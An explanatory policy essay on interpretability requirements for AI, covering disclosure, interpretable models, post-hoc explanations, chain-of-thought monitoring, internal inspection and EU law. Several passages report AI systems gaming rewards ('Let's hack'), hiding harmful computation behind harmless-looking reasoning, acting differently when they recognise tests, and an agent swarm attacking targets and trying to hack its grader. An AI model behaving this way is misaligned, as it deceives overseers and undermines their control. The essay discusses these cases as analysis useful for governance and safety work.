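# Interpretability requirements in AI governance and their trade-offs against efficiency

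## What a rule on interpretability can ask for

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can use an artificial intelligence (AI) system's design or internal workings to understand how it produces its outputs. Legislators, financial supervisors and corporate buyers have begun to require it in some form. Article 13 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, cites mortgage lending as a field where the law bars models that nobody can explain.

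People who can see how an AI system works are better able to contest its decisions, repair it or switch it off. How much an interpretability rule reduces efficiency depends on its wording, because a consumer lawyer, a bank supervisor and an AI safety researcher may each mean something different by "interpretability": published facts about a system, a model simple enough to follow, an explanation of one decision, reasoning written in readable text, or an inspection of the model's internals.

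### How a neural network gets from input to output

Most of the difficulty comes from neural networks, the kind of program behind today's most capable AI. Take a network that scores loan applications. It receives each application as a list of numbers: income, existing debt, months since the last missed payment. The first layer of the network consists of small units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input x by a number of its own, a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

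output of one neuron = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The next layer takes those results as its inputs and does the same. The last layer produces a single number, which the program converts into an estimated probability that the applicant will default.

The network's weights are set by training, not chosen by an engineer. They start out random. Software runs the network on past loans whose outcome the lender knows, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, then repeats the process many times. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training but not the behaviour that emerges.

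So the designers can look up every number in the network and still not find the reason for a refusal. In a linear formula, the weight on income shows how much an extra thousand pounds changes the score, and the change is the same for every applicant. In the network, income feeds every neuron in the first layer, some of those neurons output zero depending on the applicant's debts, and the effect of the extra thousand depends on which ones do. Neurons also don't each have a single function. Language models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, and Amodei describes the typical neuron as "an incoherent pastiche".

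A large language model adds scale and chance. GPT-3, now an old model, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, points out that the same input can therefore produce different outputs.

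Such a model is usually called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for anyone to understand and for functions that their owners keep secret. A drafter should know which problem a rule is meant to address, because ordering owners to publish a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model less complicated.

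### Two words that official texts use in opposite ways

Explainability is the ability to give a person reasons for a particular output, whether or not anyone understands the system itself. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes interpretability, which concerns how a model works internally, from explainability, which concerns why it made a particular decision. People can explain any model they understand, but many of the problems arise because they can also offer explanations of models they don't understand.

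That is the common research usage, but people drafting a rule can't assume that readers share it. NIST, the US standards agency, nearly reverses the terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), where explainability concerns a system's mechanisms and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output. In the draft AI Act, a recital called for "explainable" systems, while Article 13 called for output that users could "interpret". Grady, in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability*, warned that a strict reading of "interpret" would ban black-box algorithms outright, including random forests. A random forest combines the outputs of up to thousands of decision trees, which no one can follow as a whole even though each tree is easy to follow. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed policy documents from the EU,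 the US and the UK and found that they often rely on "coarse notions" of explanation.

The safer course is to write down what information must reach whom, and to let neither word carry the obligation alone.

### The lender and the coding agent

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that a system's interpretability depends on who needs to understand it, and they use a loan decision as an example. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused and how to score better next time. The employee at the counter passes on a decision whose logic more senior staff have settled. Developers want to improve the model. A regulator or ombudsman may examine it later. These interests conflict, since an applicant who understands the score well enough can game it. A lender like this, which scores applicants with a model and refuses the riskiest, is the first of two examples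 used here.

The other is a software company that runs a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, as a coding agent. An engineer describes a task in a few sentences. The agent reads files, writes code, and runs commands and tests, sometimes for hours, then returns the result. This case has no equivalent of the loan applicant. The company wants to know, before the next command does any damage, whether the agent is doing what the engineer asked, and by acceptable means.

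### Disclosure about the system

The least intrusive requirement leaves the model unchanged and obliges someone to disclose its purpose, training data, test results, and known failures. Official texts usually classify this as transparency.

The recipient is mostly an organisation. A lender considering a scoring model can use the documents to decide whether to buy it and which applicants not to assess with it. Many firms lack this information. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. For the coding agent, the document is usually a model card or system card, which the developer publishes with a new model. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends that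 such cards report how well overseers can follow the model's reasoning.

An applicant may learn from this kind of disclosure that a model was used in the decision and roughly which factors it uses, but not which ones mattered in their own case.

### An inherently interpretable model

A rule can instead require an inherently interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow. For example, a lender might use a short scoring table that adds points for steady income and subtracts points for a missed payment, and refuse applicants who score below a cut-off. Rudin wants such models for high-stakes decisions generally, and suggests keeping them short because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. In Rudin's main example, a model of three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely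 used in the US justice system that needs more than 130 factors.

With a table like that, an applicant can recompute the score and notice if the lender counted a missed payment twice. A loan officer can allow for a fact the table omits, and a supervisor can object to one of its rules. Someone still has to explain the result in terms the applicant understands, which *GFGE* (2026) treats as a separate requirement even for models that are readable by design.

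The label "inherently interpretable" also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat inherent interpretability as a claim until someone proves it. Researchers had assumed that attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weigh words against one another, were interpretable by design, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

No frontier model comes close to meeting this requirement, so it would effectively ban the coding agent. The closest models are experimental ones that OpenAI trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. OpenAI could trace some simple behaviours in these models from start to finish, but the models are far smaller than frontier models, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

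### A post-hoc explanation of one output

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the main techniques with credit examples. SHAP assigns each input, such as income or credit history, a share of the score. LIME makes many slightly altered versions of the application, runs the model on them and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. For example, an applicant refused on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this to correct a wrong figure or complain, for example, and laws on explaining individual decisions are meant to make that possible.

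Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge relies on it. Rudin shows how such an explanation can arise. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce its predictions quite accurately with a rule based on race, even though the first model never used race.

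Rudin concludes that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that every such explanation loses information, but they propose asking whether it is faithful enough for a given task. Their approach is more useful to someone drafting a rule, because a rule can set a threshold. But a threshold requires a way to measure faithfulness, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of a universally accepted metric among the limits of explanation techniques.

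For the coding agent, an explanation after the event is more like an incident report. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects companies to meet explanation duties for such agents by reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. If the agent deleted a customer database, that record would show which instructions it had read, which command it ran and who approved it, but not why the model chose the command. Asking the agent why is a weak substitute. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), models' answers to follow-up questions revealed less than the reasoning they wrote before giving those answers.

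### A readable chain of thought

That written reasoning is the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model produces before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains how the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, makes this text informative. A transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the text already written, so any sufficiently long calculation has to leave something in that text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway, but nothing forces them to.

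The chain of thought usually goes to an automated monitor, often another language model, set up by the developer or the company running the agent. The monitor reads it alongside the agent's actions and flags anything suspicious, and the company can then block the action or send it to a person. Models exploiting a flaw in their training tasks have written phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. But the chain of thought is an incomplete record of the model's computation, and it can look harmless when the computation is not.

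Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from a model's reasoning, actions or internals what it is doing, especially whether it will cause harm. It is a looser standard than faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The reasoning is not fully faithful because it omits a step, but any monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, regard full faithfulness as hard or impossible to measure. If they are right, regulators could not enforce a rule requiring a faithful chain of thought, but they could at least base a rule on a test of monitorability.

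Publishing chains of thought might make things worse. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend showing them to the public because developers would then feel pressure to train models to make the text presentable. Korbak and colleagues take no position for much the same reason. The Forum's members also have commercial reasons to keep the text private, but the pressure they describe is credible. A lender with an ordinary scoring network has no chain of thought to show. If it used a language model to read applications, it would be tempted to give applicants the text as the reasons for refusal, but the text is an incomplete record and can't safely be used that way. Developers could also lose the text as a safeguard by moving to latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numbers.

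### Inspection of the internals

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal features and computations that cause it. A rule could require the developer to inspect its network this way, or to give an auditor enough access to do so. Before the coding agent's release, the inspector would look for mechanisms that suppress oversight or carry out harmful instructions. A lender's validation team might check whether its network has in effect reconstructed applicants' ethnicity from their addresses. The applicant could make very little direct use of the findings.

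A legal duty to inspect a model's mechanisms is the least mature of the options. The most important question for a regulator is whether inspection can support a credible claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes this problem as largely unsolved. Amodei, whose company would be among those bound by a mandate, is enthusiastic about the research but argued against mandating it at that stage because nobody could yet say what the law should tell companies to do. He preferred that they disclose their safety practices.

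### The four components of efficiency

Efficiency covers accuracy or capability, use of computing power, speed and staff time. Accuracy is how well the lender's scores predict default, and capability is how hard a task the agent can finish. A requirement can reduce efficiency in one of these respects without reducing it in another. For example, explaining a refusal with LIME takes extra computing power, because LIME reruns the model on many altered copies of the application, but it doesn't change the model's accuracy.

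Keeping an agent monitorable can involve several trade-offs at once. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could come close to the capability of a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but used more computing power. OpenAI called this a monitorability tax, which includes both the extra computing power and any capability given up. OpenAI did not count the added waiting time, which some users would notice first.

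Delay can matter more than money. Ramachandram and colleagues give the example of stroke imaging, where a full explanation of the scan could hold up treatment. Staff time is also easy to leave out of an estimate. In Ramachandram and colleagues' lending example, the bank has to train its officers to read the model's explanations, decide whether to follow or override them, and record how they did so. Interpretability can also save labour. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. A table with a handful of entries mostly avoids this risk. Rudin also disputes that simpler models are generally less accurate on such data, so the loss of accuracy in the table below is a possibility to measure.

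| What the rule requires | Purpose | Main recipient | Main type of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure about the system | Deciding whether and where to use it | Operator, supervisor, public | Staff time |
| Inherently interpretable model | Checking any decision and the rule behind it | Affected person, operator, auditor | Accuracy or capability, on some tasks; staff time to build it |
| Post-hoc explanation of one output | Contesting or changing a decision; reconstructing an incident | Affected person, operator | Computing cost, some delay, staff time |
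| Readable chain of thought | Catching harmful actions before or as they happen | Developer, or operator with access, through a monitor | Capability, computing cost, speed |
| Inspection of internals | Searching for hidden mechanisms before release | Developer, auditor with access to the model | Specialist staff time, computing cost |

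## Whether to require interpretability at all

Every requirement in the table above has drawbacks, and governments can already control AI systems that nobody understands. They can test a system before release, make its owner pay for the damage it does, or forbid some uses. Supporters and opponents of an interpretability requirement therefore have to show whether understanding a system adds enough to these tools to justify the drawbacks.

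### Correcting or stopping a system

People can sometimes correct or stop a system they don't understand, so the simplest argument for requiring interpretability, that they can't, is wrong if taken literally. *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, written for Brookings by the public policy professor Diane Coyle, describes how the British government used an algorithm to award grades when the pandemic kept pupils from sitting their exams. Teachers had sent in the grades they expected, and the algorithm lowered many thousands of them, particularly in state schools in low-income areas. Top pupils missed the grades they needed for their university places. After a few days of uproar, the government went back to the teachers' grades. People could see that something was wrong without following the formula, because every pupil had a teacher's grade to compare with the result.

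The injustice came from the formula, which gave most weight to matching the grades each school had received in earlier years and so penalised the best pupils at schools with a poor record. It also left out small classes, so affluent private schools escaped the downgrading. Coyle thinks statisticians might have warned of this if the government had said beforehand that its aim was to prevent grade inflation. So people could stop the system by looking at its results, but they would have needed to know the rule and its purpose to prevent the harm.

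A loan applicant is in a worse position than those pupils because the applicant has only one refusal and nothing to compare it with. The company running the coding agent can stop it but may not know that it should. Understanding helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) complains that Anthropic's safety research, including its interpretability research, produces knowledge that stays inside the company. Anthropic's documentation makes users of its coding tool responsible for checking proposed commands. According to Ball, the documentation doesn't mention the evasion techniques that Anthropic's own researchers had just described in a deliberately misaligned research model.

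### Reasons for the refused applicant

A lender also owes reasons to the people it refuses, because a refusal can mean losing a home. An applicant who knows the reasons can correct a wrong figure or object that a ground is improper, for instance that the lender is using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. The lender owes reasons even if its model is accurate, because someone correctly refused still has an interest in knowing why, much as the losing side in a court case has an interest in a reasoned judgment.

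It is less clear how much interpretability the claim supports. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a judgment came about, from a justification, which shows that it was a good one. A lender could explain a refusal by reference to every weight in the network and still not justify it. Even if it couldn't explain any one refusal, it could justify its model as a whole by showing that the model predicts default well and treats groups alike.

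The applicant needs to know the actual ground of the decision and to have a reason to accept it. The explanation must be faithful, because an applicant given a plausible but false reason may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. This supports a duty to explain, but it supports requiring an inherently interpretable model only if post-hoc explanations turn out not to be faithful enough. This argument also has little bearing on the coding agent.

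### Good test results from a wrong rule

A model can score well in tests because of a pattern that will break as soon as people act on it. *Intelligible Models for Health Care* (2015), by Caruana and colleagues, gives the standard example. Hatherley and colleagues cite it on the danger that opacity conceals errors. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same records contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

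Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but only because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed a rule treating asthma as a sign of low risk would have sent these patients home without that treatment. The researchers couldn't tell whether the neural network had learned the same pattern, or others like it, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read.

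More of the usual testing would not have revealed the error, because developers normally test a model on records held back from training, and in those records, too, patients with asthma had received intensive care and survived. A trial on new patients would have revealed it, but would have endangered them. A lender could make the same mistake. Suppose it has always telephoned its riskiest customers before each payment falls due, and as a result they have rarely defaulted. A model trained on those loans would rate such customers as safe, and the lender might stop calling them.

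Besides reading the model, someone had to know enough medicine to find the asthma rule absurd. They might have missed a wrong rule that sounded sensible.

Frontier models pose a further difficulty because they may be able to tell when they are being tested. Amodei reports in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its pre-release evaluations as tests. When Anthropic's interpretability team altered the internals of a test model to make it treat an evaluation as real use, the model became more misaligned, meaning that its behaviour departed further from what its developers intended. Amodei thinks interpretability is uniquely valuable because researchers can, in principle, use it to work out what a model would do in situations they can't set up as tests. He compares it to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding the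 part that will fail next month.

### Institutions that can no longer judge their systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most far-reaching argument, which concerns whole societies. It observes that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. If AI systems do most of the work, every government could end up in that position. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps strict human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials falls behind its rivals.

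Lost understanding contributes to this process but isn't its main cause. Kulveit and colleagues think official decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI, and AI-drafted laws may become unreadable to the citizens they bind. They also expect firms to stop investing in human skills that they plan to automate. A lender that stops training people to assess loans will, some years later, employ nobody who can tell whether its model's refusals make sense. They propose, among other remedies, requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans, so that people can still deal with law, institutions and science on their own.

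It is doubtful that such a rule would achieve much. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the drift can happen while each AI system does exactly what its operator specified. An auditor who inspected the lender's model would find that it predicts default, as specified, and would see no sign of the wider problem. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the more value a limit on AI's influence sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that countries that adopt such limits alone may lose ground to those that don't. They expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. An interpretability rule that sacrificed a lot of efficiency would presumably come under the same pressure.

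The argument is also a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Even if the forecast is correct, it is a better reason to keep legislation and public administration readable than to regulate one lender's scoring model.

### The black-box surgeon

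The best-known argument against requiring interpretability is a thought experiment by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In Woods's (2022) paraphrase in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, a patient who needs an operation must choose between a black-box machine surgeon that cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. A law that barred the machine because nobody can explain it would leave ten more patients in every hundred uncured.

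The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already use treatments they cannot fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. London, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". The writer David Weinberger similarly argues that, when regulating a system, society should decide what it wants the system to achieve, such as fewer road deaths in the case of driverless cars, and judge it by whether it does.

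Hinton's example is persuasive partly because of what it takes for granted. The patient knows the cure rate, and it applies to patients like them. Suppose instead that the machine cures 90% of the kind of patient it was tested on but only 40% of everyone else. If p is the share of patients who resemble the test group, then:

overall cure rate = 0.9 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

This falls to the human surgeon's 80% when p is 0.8, so the human is the better choice if more than one patient in five differs from the test group. The 90% figure doesn't show whether that is the case.

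The example also leaves out a third option, a machine surgeon that people can understand. If that machine cured 89% of patients, requiring interpretability would mean one fewer cure per hundred patients instead of ten fewer. Rudin expects little or no gap in accuracy between interpretable and black-box models on structured data, such as a lender's records.

Finally, the patient and the surgeon want the same thing. Coyle makes this point about diagnosis and about fraud detection, where a bank and its customers share an interest. The interests of a lender and a refused applicant differ. A more accurate model saves the lender money and may make loans cheaper for other people, but the refused applicant gets nothing in exchange for the missing explanation. The public seems to see a similar difference. In a study of citizens' juries that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less inclined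 to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings. Hinton's argument therefore doesn't apply to lending without further support.

London's comparison with drugs is also conditional, because regulators accept a drug with an unknown mechanism on the basis of trials that measured what happens to patients who take it. An AI system's high score on stored scans is weaker evidence. Anyone who relies on the aspirin precedent should also want AI systems to be tested in trials that measure patient outcomes.

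### Better outcomes from a less accurate system

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that accuracy does not guarantee better outcomes, because a correct diagnosis helps the patient only if a doctor acts on it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they find it opaque. Doctors may also want something other than maximum accuracy. In one interview study, some pathologists wanted the system only to point out suspicious regions for them to examine themselves.

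A less accurate system could lead to more correct decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 75% of cases. A black box is right in 90%, but they follow it only 60% of the time. A readable system is right in 87%, and they follow it 90% of the time.

black box: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%

readable system: 0.9 × 87% + 0.1 × 75% = 85.8%

The calculation assumes that doctors are no more likely to follow the advice when it is right. The result is also fragile, because the black box would do better if doctors followed it in more than 72% of cases. A hospital might reach that rate by training its staff, without changing the model.

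Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate system may produce better results. They rely on studies of how people respond to algorithms, not on a trial comparing such a system with a more accurate one in patients. London's position allows for this possibility, because he objects to simpler models only where nobody has shown that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. Their remaining disagreement is largely about which side bears the burden of proof.

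The reply is also a weak basis for legislation. It gives developers and hospitals a reason to prefer interpretable systems, but a hospital that sees better results with one will choose it without being required to. Hatherley and colleagues explicitly don't call for an end to opaque systems in medicine. Their argument also depends on a person who may distrust the system's advice deciding whether to act on it, so it doesn't apply where a lender refuses applicants automatically or an agent executes its own commands.

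### Opaque human decision-makers

One argument against requiring interpretability is that human decisions are opaque too. In a 2019 article on whether critics of algorithms apply a double standard, Zerilli and colleagues observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer who rejects an applicant because of a bad first impression may sincerely blame the applicant's debts. If society accepts that officer's decisions, the argument goes, it has no good reason to reject a model for being opaque.

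Hatherley and colleagues accept this as a strong objection to banning opaque systems altogether, but point out that interpretable systems could still be better. Scale is another reason to treat the cases differently. A prejudiced loan officer affects the customers of one branch, while a flawed model affects every applicant, and another lender that buys the model gets the same flaw. Amodei similarly argues that humans vary enormously, whereas AI companies train frontier models with broadly similar methods, which may fail in the same way at the same time.

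Loan officers are also accountable. A manager can question or dismiss an officer and compare their decisions with a colleague's, and the officer knows it. Kulveit and colleagues add that human officials and soldiers can refuse an order, which has long limited what institutions can do. These checks work without anyone understanding a person's brain. A lender that replaces its officers with a model loses some of these checks and needs a substitute.

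A higher standard may also be easier for a machine to meet. An auditor can submit the same application a thousand times, changing only the postcode, and compare the scores, which nobody can do with a loan officer. The double-standard argument works well against a demand for perfect transparency, but it gives no reason to forgo checks that are easy on machines and impossible on people. It may even be a reason to expect more of people, because if a refused applicant deserves reasons, the loan officer should give them too.

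### An unclear concept and immature methods

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the concept is too unclear for people to rely on it as much as they do. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, which they could pursue directly. The conflicting definitions in official texts support her first point, though a drafter can avoid the problem by not relying on the word.

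Krishnan's other point is harder to answer. A regulator worried that a model disadvantages an ethnic group can compare refusal rates without examining how the model works. But someone still has to decide what counts as success. Coyle cites an estimate that algorithmic bail decisions could shrink the US prison population by 40% with no increase in reoffending, but the same algorithm might refuse bail to a higher proportion of people from minorities. An explanation of the model can reveal this conflict between aims but can't settle it, and an outcome test can't settle it either until someone chooses the outcome.

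The complaint that interpretability methods are immature comes from people who want the field to succeed. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work, though he preferred disclosure to a mandate. Anthropic had by then identified over 30 million features, or internal representations of concepts, in one mid-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei expected a reliable "MRI for AI" in five to ten years, but he thought systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

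In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the Princeton researcher Kapoor says interpretability research is valuable but "not a silver bullet," and doubts that it should be the central pillar of AI safety.

The objection that inspection methods are immature applies to the internals of large networks, not to a scoring table, which a lender could adopt now. A regulator who rejects inspection for this reason and orders behavioural tests instead is relying on another immature method when the risk is that powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether they might do so. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

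### Amodei's change of position in 2026

Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. In January 2026 he still wanted legislation to start with disclosure, and warned that overly prescriptive laws could produce "safety theater", tests that waste time without making anything safer. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was calling for binding regulation modeled on aviation's because he had concluded that the risks were no longer hypothetical, chiefly due to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. His proposed measures don't include a requirement to make models interpretable or to inspect their internals.

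In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety work could catch up. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and wanted other companies to do the same. According to Ball, he named interpretability as one of four fields that would benefit from the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace overall. He does not name interpretability in any of these headings, but he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

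His view of mandates in general has changed a great deal, but his proposals still treat interpretability as something to research and use rather than explicitly require. Embedded evaluators might narrow the difference in practice, because with an employee's access they could apply whatever inspection tools exist at the time without the law having to prescribe one.

### When each argument holds

Whether to require interpretability depends largely on whether anyone can measure the outcomes that matter. Hinton and London are right where a trial has followed enough people who resemble the future users. A lender can measure outcomes only partly, because it learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans but never whether those it refused would have. Its accuracy figures therefore leave out wrongful refusals, and giving applicants reasons is one of the few ways to find them.

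The coding agent is difficult to evaluate by testing because serious failures are rare. If it completes 1,000 independent test tasks without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A company that gives it 10,000 tasks a day could still see up to about 30 serious failures daily. This bound also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

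Errors also differ in whether people can undo them. Coyle expects that holding black-box systems to account will almost always mean monitoring their results afterwards. That can work for a lender, which can reopen a wrongly refused application, though the applicant may have lost the house by then. It can work even for the surgeon, because although deaths can't be undone, the hospital will notice a falling cure rate and can withdraw the machine. Monitoring works badly if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Amodei's September essay describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure before anyone stopped it.

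The last condition is that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. An ordinary scoring network meets this condition because it computes the same score from the same numbers, no matter who submits them. A frontier model may behave differently when tested, in which case more testing can increase people's confidence in the model without making it safer.

For the lender, this favours testing the model thoroughly as a whole and giving faithful reasons to each person it refuses. A legal preference for simple models would be justified only if they were also found to be nearly as accurate. For the coding agent, all three conditions count against relying on test results alone. But such agents are also the systems researchers are least able to explain, so companies today can only meet requirements that stop short of full understanding, such as keeping the agent's reasoning readable to a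 monitor or giving outside evaluators access.

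## Writing a duty to explain decisions about individuals

EU data protection law and US credit law already require a lender that refuses someone a loan to give them reasons, and the AI Act adds further duties. These laws differ in who must explain, to whom and in how much detail, and anyone drafting a new rule can borrow from them. They have little bearing on the coding agent, which doesn't make decisions about individuals.

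### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

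Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears instead in recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble. Lawyers long disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question on 27 February 2025 in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the company cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided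 that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. By then there were signs that the explanation was also false, because the score and other information she had received showed very good credit standing.

The court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

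The CJEU instead recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". It required the company to describe, in plain and concise terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A company has this duty even if its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice, because most people could not follow them. For a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how much different data would have changed the result.

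"Actually" is the most useful word in the judgment for a drafter because it legally requires an explanation to be faithful to the model, not just plausible. If CK's real profile differed from the one the company showed her, the company has to explain the difference.

The judgment also contains a good model for a secrecy exception. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

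The weak point of this duty is that people can't fully verify the explanation themselves. The court in Vienna had worried that a company could supply incorrect information, and the expert's formula and list of scores were meant to prevent that. The CJEU didn't include either in the minimum that a person must receive. CK can check that the company holds the right data about her, but she depends on an authority or court to find out whether it used those data as described.

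Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, but an earlier ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA makes it harder for a lender to avoid the article by having an employee approve each refusal. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. Dun & Bradstreet therefore owed CK an explanation even though it was the phone operator that had refused her.

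The GDPR doesn't prohibit any type of model, but a lender that can't explain why its neural network refused someone a loan can't meet the CJEU's standard. It has to find a faithful way of explaining the network or use another model.

### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The AI Act provides for explanations to three recipients. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that buys its scoring model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

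The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures (Article 14 governs the oversight itself). They must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose model has no such capacity could argue that it has nothing to describe, though it would still have to meet the general transparency standard.

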